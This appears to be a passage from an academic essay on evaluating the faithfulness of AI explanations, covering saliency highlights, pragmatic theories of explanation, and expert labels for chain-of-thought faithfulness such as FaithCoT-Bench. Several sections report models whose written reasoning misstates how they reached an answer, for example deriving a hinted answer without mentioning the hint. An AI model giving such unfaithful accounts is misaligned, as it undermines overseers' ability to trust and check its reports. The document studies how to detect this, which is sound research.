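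Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022) later made the same point more generally in *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*. They argued that an explanation's success depends on what people understand from it as well as on the information it contains. They drew on the everyday concepts people use to explain behaviour to identify what existing methods leave out and where readers are therefore likely to misinterpret the explanations.

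### Who settles what

The revision implies a division of labour. Readers determine what an explanation claims, and experiments on the model determine whether the claim is true. For an explanation $E$ of a model $M$ and an audience $A$, let $r_A(E)$ be the claim that the audience takes the explanation to make. Then

$$\text{faithfulness of } E \text{ for } A = T\big(r_A(E),\, M\big)$$

where $T$ is how accurate a claim is about the model. The audience appears only inside $r_A$. Once the claim is fixed, nobody's opinion of it affects the result.

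This way of dividing the work also handles disagreements between audiences. *Explanation for Whom?*, a 2026 conference paper, observes that a developer and a regulator can carefully read the same plot of importance scores and still disagree about whether it has explained anything. Suppose both see the highlight "disappointed" for the review about Iran. The developer wants to know which words the predictor can work from. The regulator wants to know whether a country's name influenced the label. Each reading calls for its own experiment on the predictor that adds up word scores:

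| What the reader takes the highlight to mean | Experiment | Total | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Disappointed" is enough for a negative label | Keep only that word | −0.5 | true |
| The label would change without "disappointed" | Delete that word | −1 | false |
| Nothing else was needed for this label | Replace "Iran" with "Hawaii" | 0.5 | false |

The developer can call the highlight faithful and the regulator can call it unfaithful without contradiction, because they are judging different claims. A regulator who adopted the developer's reading would have to accept the developer's verdict. *Explanation for Whom?* recommends a record that gives a separate, marked answer to each legitimate question about the same decision, so that the differences stay visible. For this predictor, the record would contain at least the three lines in the table.

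It is difficult to find out what readers think. Jacovi and Goldberg derived their two readings by argument and did not test them on people. Experiments on heat-maps suggest that people's readings may be messy. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 crowd workers 150 sentences each, with the words shaded in different strengths of colour. The workers rated how important they thought one word in each sentence had been to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers had chosen the shades at random, so sensible and absurd explanations were equally likely.

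The shades affected the ratings, as they should, but so did unrelated factors. Workers gave lower ratings to short words and higher ratings to words in short sentences. They also gave higher ratings to strongly positive or negative words, probably because they thought such words ought to matter in a review. Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) found in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* that the shading of neighbouring words changes how important a word seems. Readers can also misread explanations written in sentences, as Levy and colleagues found for chains of thought.

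Plausibility can therefore influence the evaluation when people interpret the explanation. If "terrible" and "the" have the same shade, many people will read the heat-map as showing that "terrible" mattered more. It would be unfair to call an accurate heat-map unfaithful because readers misinterpret it. Schuff and colleagues point out that people can misunderstand even an entirely faithful explanation. A better display can help. When they replaced the shading with bar charts, word length no longer affected the ratings.

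Readers' impressions should not always determine what an explanation is taken to claim. When a method comes with a stated meaning, such as "a darker shade means a higher score", researchers should test that statement against the model and check separately whether readers understand it. Readers' impressions matter more when nobody has stated a meaning, as is usually the case with a bare highlight. Researchers can then show people some explanations, ask which of several statements they think each one implies, and choose an interpretation before running the experiments.

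Asking "What does this highlight tell you about the model?" requires human judgement, so the broad reading of the exclusion rule would forbid it. The narrow reading would allow it, because nobody has to say whether the explanation is good.

### Whether accuracy depends on the audience

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether the audience belongs in a theory of explanation. According to *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the goodness criteria and the grasp-ability test* (2018), a non-pragmatic theory treats an explanation as the correct answer to a question, whoever is asking, while a pragmatic theory treats it as a good answer to give to a particular audience, so a correct answer may be a bad one for that audience. Michael Strevens, who takes the non-pragmatic side, compares the study of how scientists communicate to an astronomer's study of the atmosphere, which is useful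 only for seeing past the distortion to the stars.

Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, give the pragmatic side a precise form. They measure the goodness of an explanation $m$ by how much it helps the listener:

$$\text{Goodness}(m) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid m)\, R(a) \;-\; \sum_a \pi_0(a)\, R(a)$$

Here $R(a)$ is how well the action $a$ turns out in the actual situation, $\pi(a \mid m)$ is the probability that the listener takes $a$ after hearing the explanation $m$, and $\pi_0(a)$ is the probability that the listener takes $a$ without hearing it. The listener's goals can be abstract, such as knowing how to bring about or prevent similar events.

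How good an explanation is on this definition depends heavily on the audience, but whether it is true does not, because "this happened because of that" is true only if the second event was a cause of the first. Harding and colleagues apply this to a well-known passage by Norwood Russell Hanson about a death on the road. A physician blames bleeding, a barrister the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder a faulty brake and a town planner some tall shrubs at the corner. Bas van Fraassen concluded that the relation between an explanation and what it explains varies with the context. Harding and colleagues reply that all four people describe parts of the same causal network, each choosing the part that will help their listeners.

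On their account, a true explanation can also do harm. A pigeon has learned to peck at anything red, and it has just pecked at a scarlet target. Bob wants to buy more targets that it will peck at. He knows that scarlet works but not whether crimson or blue would, so he has four possible shopping lists. He gets 1 point if he picks the right list and 0 otherwise. With no explanation he can only guess, so he gets 0.25 points on average.

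If Alice tells Bob that the pigeon pecked because the target was red, he buys scarlet and crimson and gets the full point, so the explanation has a goodness of 0.75. If she tells him that it pecked because the target was scarlet, which is also true, he reasons that she would have said "red" if other reds worked, so he buys only scarlet and gets nothing. The goodness is −0.25, so he would have done better by guessing.

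Readers can draw the same kind of inference from a highlight, assuming that "Iran" had no influence because the system would otherwise have marked it. That inference is reasonable when the speaker is helpful and knows the causes, as Harding and colleagues assume of Alice. But an explanation method may not be designed to be helpful in this way, and a selector trained on human rationales has learned to leave out certain causes. Evaluations therefore need to test what readers infer from omissions as much as what they infer from the marked words.

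*The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Páez, 2020) challenges the importance of truth more directly. Philosophers of science traditionally require an explanation to be true, and Páez argues that explanations of opaque models usually cannot meet this condition. He therefore wants the field to aim for understanding, which people can gain from idealised models that are literally false. On his view, a simplified stand-in for a neural network need not be entirely faithful.

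This threatens faithfulness evaluation less than it first appears to. Jacovi and Goldberg had already accepted that any simplification is wrong somewhere and asked only for explanations that are faithful enough. Researchers still have to compare a false simplification with the model to find out whether it teaches people about the model or misleads them. Páez also rejects the view that any explanation is acceptable, and criticises van Fraassen's theory for lacking "any sort of objectivity".

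Nyrup and Robinson (2022) go furthest in tying explanation to its audience. In *Explanatory pragmatism*, they hold that a system is explainable only relative to particular people and purposes, to the extent that someone can give those people the information they need to draw the relevant conclusions. In one of their examples, a system forecasts traffic jams at a junction from camera images, using the simple rule that activity in a certain group of pixels makes a jam more likely. If the pixels show the turn-off onto a road leading to the junction, people can work out when the forecasts will fail, for example during roadworks. But if the same number of pixels are scattered over several cameras, people learn almost nothing from an equally accurate statement of the rule.

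Nyrup and Robinson also consider a difficult case for their own view. An AI system predicts that a patient will not recover from a coma, and the relatives, who believe in astrology, ask why. If the explanation only had to help them tell a coherent story about the illness, an answer about the position of the stars could count as a good one. Nyrup and Robinson accept this but point out that people almost always want the story to be true as well, and that giving families only a comforting story may be manipulative.

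This case shows that how good an explanation is can depend on the audience even when its faithfulness does not. The astrological answer may be good for the relatives and useless to a doctor, but it misdescribes the system to both, because the system does not use the stars. Aarhus University's *New article by Rune Nyrup* (2026) summarises a later version of the framework, which treats faithfulness as a technical property that contributes to an explanation's quality alongside people's goals, tools and contexts.

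Morreale, Serrà and Mitsufuji (2026) suggest, more radically, that explanations may not exist inside a model, ready to be extracted. This is partly right for highlights, since what a highlight means depends on its readers. But the predictor in the example still outputs "positive" when "Hawaii" replaces "Iran", regardless of who is reading or what they hoped to learn. Anyone claiming that faithfulness itself depends on the audience would have to argue that facts like this one do too.

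How much accuracy is enough depends on the audience. Nyrup and Robinson compare "good explanation" with "tall". The same height, 180 centimetres, is tall for a miner and short for a basketball player. "Faithful enough" works similarly. A heat-map that gets the three most important words right and the rest wrong may be good enough for a developer looking for one large error, but it would not be for a regulator who needs to know whether a country's name had any influence at all.

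## Expert labels for chains of thought

Some researchers openly break the exclusion rule. They ask experts to judge whether a chain of thought is faithful, then use those judgements as ground truth for grading automatic methods. Even the narrow reading of the rule forbids this, because the experts are judging the explanation itself. Several later papers rely on one such set of labels, *FaithCoT-Bench*.

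### Two annotators and eight signs

The collection contains over 1,000 chains written by Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The questions cover logic, algebra, biomedicine and common misconceptions. Two experts in language-model reasoning labelled the chains in three rounds:

1. Each expert worked alone and recorded whether the chain was faithful, how confident they were and, for an unfaithful chain, the reason and the steps responsible.
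2. They discussed the cases on which they disagreed or had low confidence, and tried to persuade each other.
3. They checked each other's labels against a more detailed list of faults and discussed the remaining disagreements. They discarded any case they could not settle.

The experts labelled more than 300 chains unfaithful, for one of two main reasons. In *post-hoc reasoning*, the model settles on an answer and then writes steps to justify it. The four signs are explaining mainly the chosen option, saying little about why the others fail, revising earlier conclusions to fit the answer, and sounding confident without good grounds. In a *spurious reasoning chain*, the steps look coherent but have no real connection to the question or the answer. Its signs are a skipped necessary step, an unexplained reversal of a conclusion, weak or irrelevant reasons, and mostly incoherent reasoning. Skipped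 steps were the most common sign, appearing in about 24% of cases.

Some of the published examples are persuasive. In one, the model has to give the surname of a New Yorker called Bernie who became famous in the 1980s for a controversial act. It writes in its chain of thought that the answer must start with "Bernie", then picks "Goetz". That answer is correct but doesn't start with "Bernie", so the stated rule cannot have led the model to it.

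Other labels are harder to defend. A model was asked what "coma" originally stood for, and it wrote that the word comes from the Greek for deep sleep, so it never stood for a phrase. This is a sensible way to reach the correct answer, but the annotators marked it unfaithful for "Overturning previous reasoning without giving any explanation". Their reason for marking an answer about an ethnic group that loves dancing unfaithful was "Seems to be using post-hoc reasoning", which is a claim about the order of events inside the model, though they had only the text to judge from.

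### The case for labelling by eye

The paper presenting the collection accepts much of Jacovi and Goldberg's argument. It says that no ground truth is available because nobody can observe a model's internal reasoning, and it offers the visible signs as "practical substitutes". It defends them by arguing that unfaithful reasoning often leaves traces in the text, which a careful reader can learn to recognise.

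They also argue that users need verdicts on single cases. An experiment might show that a model's chains are unfaithful 20% of the time, but a doctor reading one chain wants to know whether that one is faithful. This need is real, and most automatic tests of chains of thought report only averages.

The need does not make the signs reliable, however. Doctors can diagnose some diseases from a rash because others have compared rashes with laboratory results. Nobody had tested the eight signs in a similar way when the collection appeared, and the researchers list this as future work. Even if unfaithfulness often leaves traces, some unfaithful chains will show none, and annotators who look for traces will label them faithful.

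### Agreement without accuracy

The two annotators' final agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa and multiplied by 100, ranged from 81.0 to 97.2 across the four subjects. These scores are evidence that the annotators came to apply the same standard, though the researchers present them as evidence that the labels are reliable ground truth. Two annotators could agree perfectly by marking every wrong answer unfaithful, without knowing anything about how a model reasons.

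Discussing disputed labels and discarding the unresolved ones also raises agreement by design. Suppose two annotators each call 50 of 100 chains unfaithful and agree on 80 of the 100. Their kappa is 0.6. They then settle 12 of the 20 disputed cases by discussion and discard the other 8. Kappa on the remaining 92 is 1, although nobody has learned anything about the models. The discarded cases are also likely to be those where the text isn't enough to tell whether the chain is faithful.

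People who work independently can agree much less. In *SpatialChain* (2026), a benchmark of spatial reasoning about pictures, two annotators independently scored each chain. Their agreement with each other on faithfulness was no higher than a language model judge's agreement with individual annotators, which was 0.488. The paper calls faithfulness "an intrinsically subjective judgment".

Independent annotators agree more when the text contains the answer. *GRACE* (2026) has human labels for 2,044 steps in 437 chains, and agreement on whether a step was faithful reached 0.82. Its annotators judged each step against a source text and the earlier steps, all of which they could read. "Faithful" there means faithful to the source, so this agreement does not show that people can judge faithfulness to a model.

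### Language models as judges

Researchers increasingly use language models instead of human annotators to judge faithfulness. *FaithCoT-Bench* compared several such judges and automatic tests with its human labels. A judge that read the whole chain matched the labels best in 13 of 16 combinations of model and subject, with $F_1$ scores from about 42 to 79 out of 100. But this judge read the same kind of text as the annotators, and its instructions defined faithfulness in much the same terms as theirs. The result therefore shows that a language model can partly reproduce the annotators' verdicts, but doesn't establish whether those verdicts are right.

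Verdicts depend on the instructions used to reach them. In Young's comparison of ways to detect whether a chain of thought acknowledges a hint, agreement between the combined method and Claude (measured by kappa) was 0.28 overall and only 0.06 for hints that appealed to someone's opinion.

Often the only check on a model used as a judge is whether it agrees with people. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026), a paper on models that control robots, four people labelled 100 reasoning traces. Google's Gemini matched the majority label on 87–95% of them, depending on which link in the reasoning was being judged, with kappas from 0.385 to 0.720. The researchers then had Gemini label the whole dataset and trained another model on its labels. If the four people mistook good prose for faithfulness, the trained model would learn the same mistake.

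A model judge's agreement with people also varies between tasks. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) tested how much chains of thought affect answers, and two people independently labelled 500 results. Their verdicts matched the model judge's on 73.8% of the 107 cases it had judged.

### Wrong answers and unfaithful labels

Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi audited the expert labels in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*. They sorted the chains by whether the model's answer was right. The counts differ between the paper that introduced the collection and the later release they used:

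| Answer | Label | Original paper | Later release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Faithful | 605 | 682 |
| Right | Unfaithful | 185 | 107 |
| Wrong | Faithful | 189 | 281 |
| Wrong | Unfaithful | 204 | 233 |

In the later release, 69% of the chains labelled unfaithful end in a wrong answer, compared with 52% in the original counts, so the exact figure should not carry much weight. The revision also gives reason to be cautious about the labels themselves. The later release has 120 more chains in total but 78 fewer with right answers and unfaithful labels, so at least 78 of the original 185 in that group were removed or labelled differently.

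To find out how well various signals predict the labels, Angdembay and colleagues used the *AUROC*. This is the chance that a signal ranks a randomly chosen unfaithful chain as more suspicious than a randomly chosen faithful one, with ties counting as half. A perfect signal scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. For a signal that only says yes or no,

$$\text{AUROC} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 + t - f)$$

where $t$ is the share of unfaithful chains it flags and $f$ is the share of faithful chains it flags. Flagging every wrong answer in the later release catches 69% of the unfaithful chains and 29% of the faithful ones, which gives 0.70.

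They compared this with a judge, GPT-4o-mini, which saw the question and the chain but not the correct answer. They also tested the collection's own *step-removal* score. For a chain $C$ with steps $c_1, \dots, c_T$ and answer $a$, this is

$$S = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{i=1}^{T} \big|\, P(a \mid C) - P(a \mid C \setminus c_i) \,\big|$$

or the average change in the answer's probability when one step is missing. A high score is supposed to mean that the chain is faithful, because the answer depends on its steps.

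| Signal | All chains | Right answers only | Wrong answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer is wrong | 0.696 | | |
| Model judge | 0.782 | 0.830 | 0.679 |
| Step removal | 0.349 | 0.333 | 0.470 |

The judge's row covers all 1,303 labelled chains, and the other two cover the 633 for which every score was available. Whether the answer was wrong predicted the labels about as well as or better than every automatic test in the audit. The judge predicted them better still, so the labels reflect more than whether the answer was wrong. However, the judge was less accurate on wrong answers, where most of the unfaithful labels are. The step-removal score did worse than guessing, usually rating the chains that experts called unfaithful as more faithful than the others.

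### A flawless chain

One case in the audit shows what annotators can miss. Llama 3.1 8B answered an algebra problem with option E, which was wrong. The researchers asked again and added a hint in which the user suggested the correct option, B. The model then wrote a derivation of B without mentioning the hint. Each step follows from the one before, so an annotator looking for the eight signs would probably find none and label the chain faithful.

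Even here, the hint may not have caused the answer. Llama's answers varied between attempts, and it solved 59% of such problems when the researchers asked them again without a hint, so it might have reached B on a second attempt anyway. To be confident about a particular case, a researcher would have to ask the question many times with and without the hint.

### Three ways to read the conflict

The annotators may have been marking bad reasoning, which could explain the audit's results. Most of the eight signs would lose a student marks in an exam, and bad reasoning often leads to wrong answers. Angdembay and colleagues acknowledge that the annotators may also have known which answers were wrong. But the annotators called more than half of the chains with wrong answers faithful, so they were not simply penalising mistakes.

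Unfaithful chains might also actually be more common when the answer is wrong. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, looked for such a link without annotators. They gave models arithmetic problems, changed one intermediate value, and checked whether the new answer was the one the change required. GLM-5.3 gave the required answer 50.7% of the time overall and 58.1% on problems it had solved before the change. However, a model has to calculate correctly to pass this test, and one that is bad at arithmetic will tend to fail both versions. The number of operations in the problem accounted for 42.8% of the gap between the two rates. The result is therefore weak evidence that the link in the expert labels reflects faithfulness.

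A second explanation is that the step-removal score is faulty. Suppose a model can easily solve a problem and writes three steps. Deleting any one step lowers the probability of its answer by only 0.02, because the model can work out the missing part, so the chain scores 0.02. On a harder problem, the model follows a hint and writes three steps towards the hinted answer. Without the hint, it cannot recover from a missing step, so the deletions lower the probability by 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. This chain scores 0.3 and looks far more faithful, although it leaves out the hint that the answer came from.

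Angdembay and colleagues tested this with labels that did not depend on annotators. They collected chains in which a model had switched from a wrong answer to the hinted right one without mentioning the hint, and compared them with chains in which it had been right without a hint. The step-removal score again tended to rank the two groups in the wrong order, with an AUROC of 0.389 for Llama and 0.251 for Qwen. Annotators' standards cannot explain this result, and neither can a dislike of wrong answers, since all these chains end in right answers.

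This makes it hard to blame the original conflict entirely on the annotators, but it does not show that their labels are correct. The experiment gives reason to call the hinted chains unfaithful, but much less reason to call the others faithful, because a model that solves an easy problem unaided may still write steps it does not use. The unhinted chains also come from problems the model could solve, where deleting a step would matter less anyway. Angdembay and colleagues accept that this part of the test favours their explanation.

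The third reading fits the evidence best. The annotators assess whether the text makes a good argument for the answer, the step-removal score measures how much the answer depends on the text, and the hint experiment checks whether the text leaves out a cause. A faithful chain should do well on the last two, but a chain can do well on either one and fail the other. In the hinted algebra problem, the hint determined which option the model derived, but the derivation may still have helped it write "B" at the end. Removing steps would not reveal the hint's influence, because none of the steps mentioned the hint.

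There is some evidence that the expert labels overlap with hidden influence, but it is too inconsistent to validate them. Angdembay and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish hinted from unhinted chains using Llama's internal states, then applied it to the expert-labelled chains. Among chains with wrong answers, it separated faithful from unfaithful ones slightly better than chance, with an average AUROC of 0.616. The same method failed for Qwen (0.484). When the hinted chains came from logic questions instead of mathematics, the method worked weakly for Qwen and failed for Llama.

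### Detectors that learn from the labels

Some newer methods examine a model's internal states but still use the expert labels as the standard. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) traces which internal features contribute to selected words in each sentence. It builds one graph from these traces and another from the model's representations of the sentences, and treats a large mismatch between the two as a sign of unfaithfulness. Annotators lack this kind of evidence, so if the method detected a hidden influence behind a chain that reads well, the detection would probably count as an error when compared with their labels.

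*Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested a detector on both kinds of label. With Llama 3.1 8B, the detector had a balanced accuracy of 0.884 on chains that followed a misleading hint, which were labelled by whether the text disclosed the hint's influence. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on faithful chains and the accuracy on unfaithful ones, so guessing scores 0.5. On the four sets of expert labels, the detector scored between 0.621 and 0.773. Small language models used as judges did poorly on both kinds of label, and Llama as a judge scored only 0.425 on the hinted chains.

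Wang, He and colleagues fed finished chains into Llama or Qwen3 and recorded that model's internal states, but other models had written many of the chains. The detector was therefore often measuring how one model responds to another's text. That may be a useful way to classify chains, but in those cases the detector's success is not direct evidence of how the model that wrote the chain reached its answer.

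### What the text can settle

Readers can check a chain's logic, and so, to some extent, can language models. In *C2-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) took 450 correct solutions to mathematics problems and replaced one step in each with a plausible but illogical one. Three language models noticed the fault in 82.7% to 94.7% of cases when shown the altered step and the steps before it, though one of them also objected to 29.6% of the sound steps. When asked to find the fault in the whole chain, they named the exact step only 55.8% to 68.0% of the time. They were worse at noticing gaps, and still gave chains about 3 out of 4 for completeness after the researchers deleted 70% of the middle steps.

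Mittal and Arike call these properties faithfulness, but they mean that the steps follow from one another and that none is missing. No model produced the altered solutions by reasoning in the way they describe, so there is no process for them to represent. The test works because everything it asks about is on the page. Several of the eight signs also have a part that a reader can check on the page and a part that depends on the model:

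| Sign | What a reader can establish | What needs an experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped step | The argument needs a step that is not there | Whether the model carried out the step internally |
| Unexplained reversal | Two statements conflict | Whether the earlier statement affected the answer |
| One-sided explanation | The chain says little about the other options | Whether the model had settled on its answer before it wrote the chain |
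| Irrelevant reasons | The reasons do not support the answer | Whether the model relied on them anyway |

An annotator who marks a chain down for citing irrelevant reasons may be making the same mistake as the doctor who rejects an accurate explanation of a bad diagnosis, because the model may have actually used those reasons. A skipped step is equally ambiguous, since a chain that leaves out a step is accurate if the model skipped it too.

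A contradiction between the chain and the answer is stronger evidence. If the steps lead to one option and the model gives another, as in the question about Bernie, the chain cannot be a complete account of how the model chose. An annotator can establish this without running the model. Establishing that a chain is faithful is much harder, because the annotator would have to rule out every influence the text omits.
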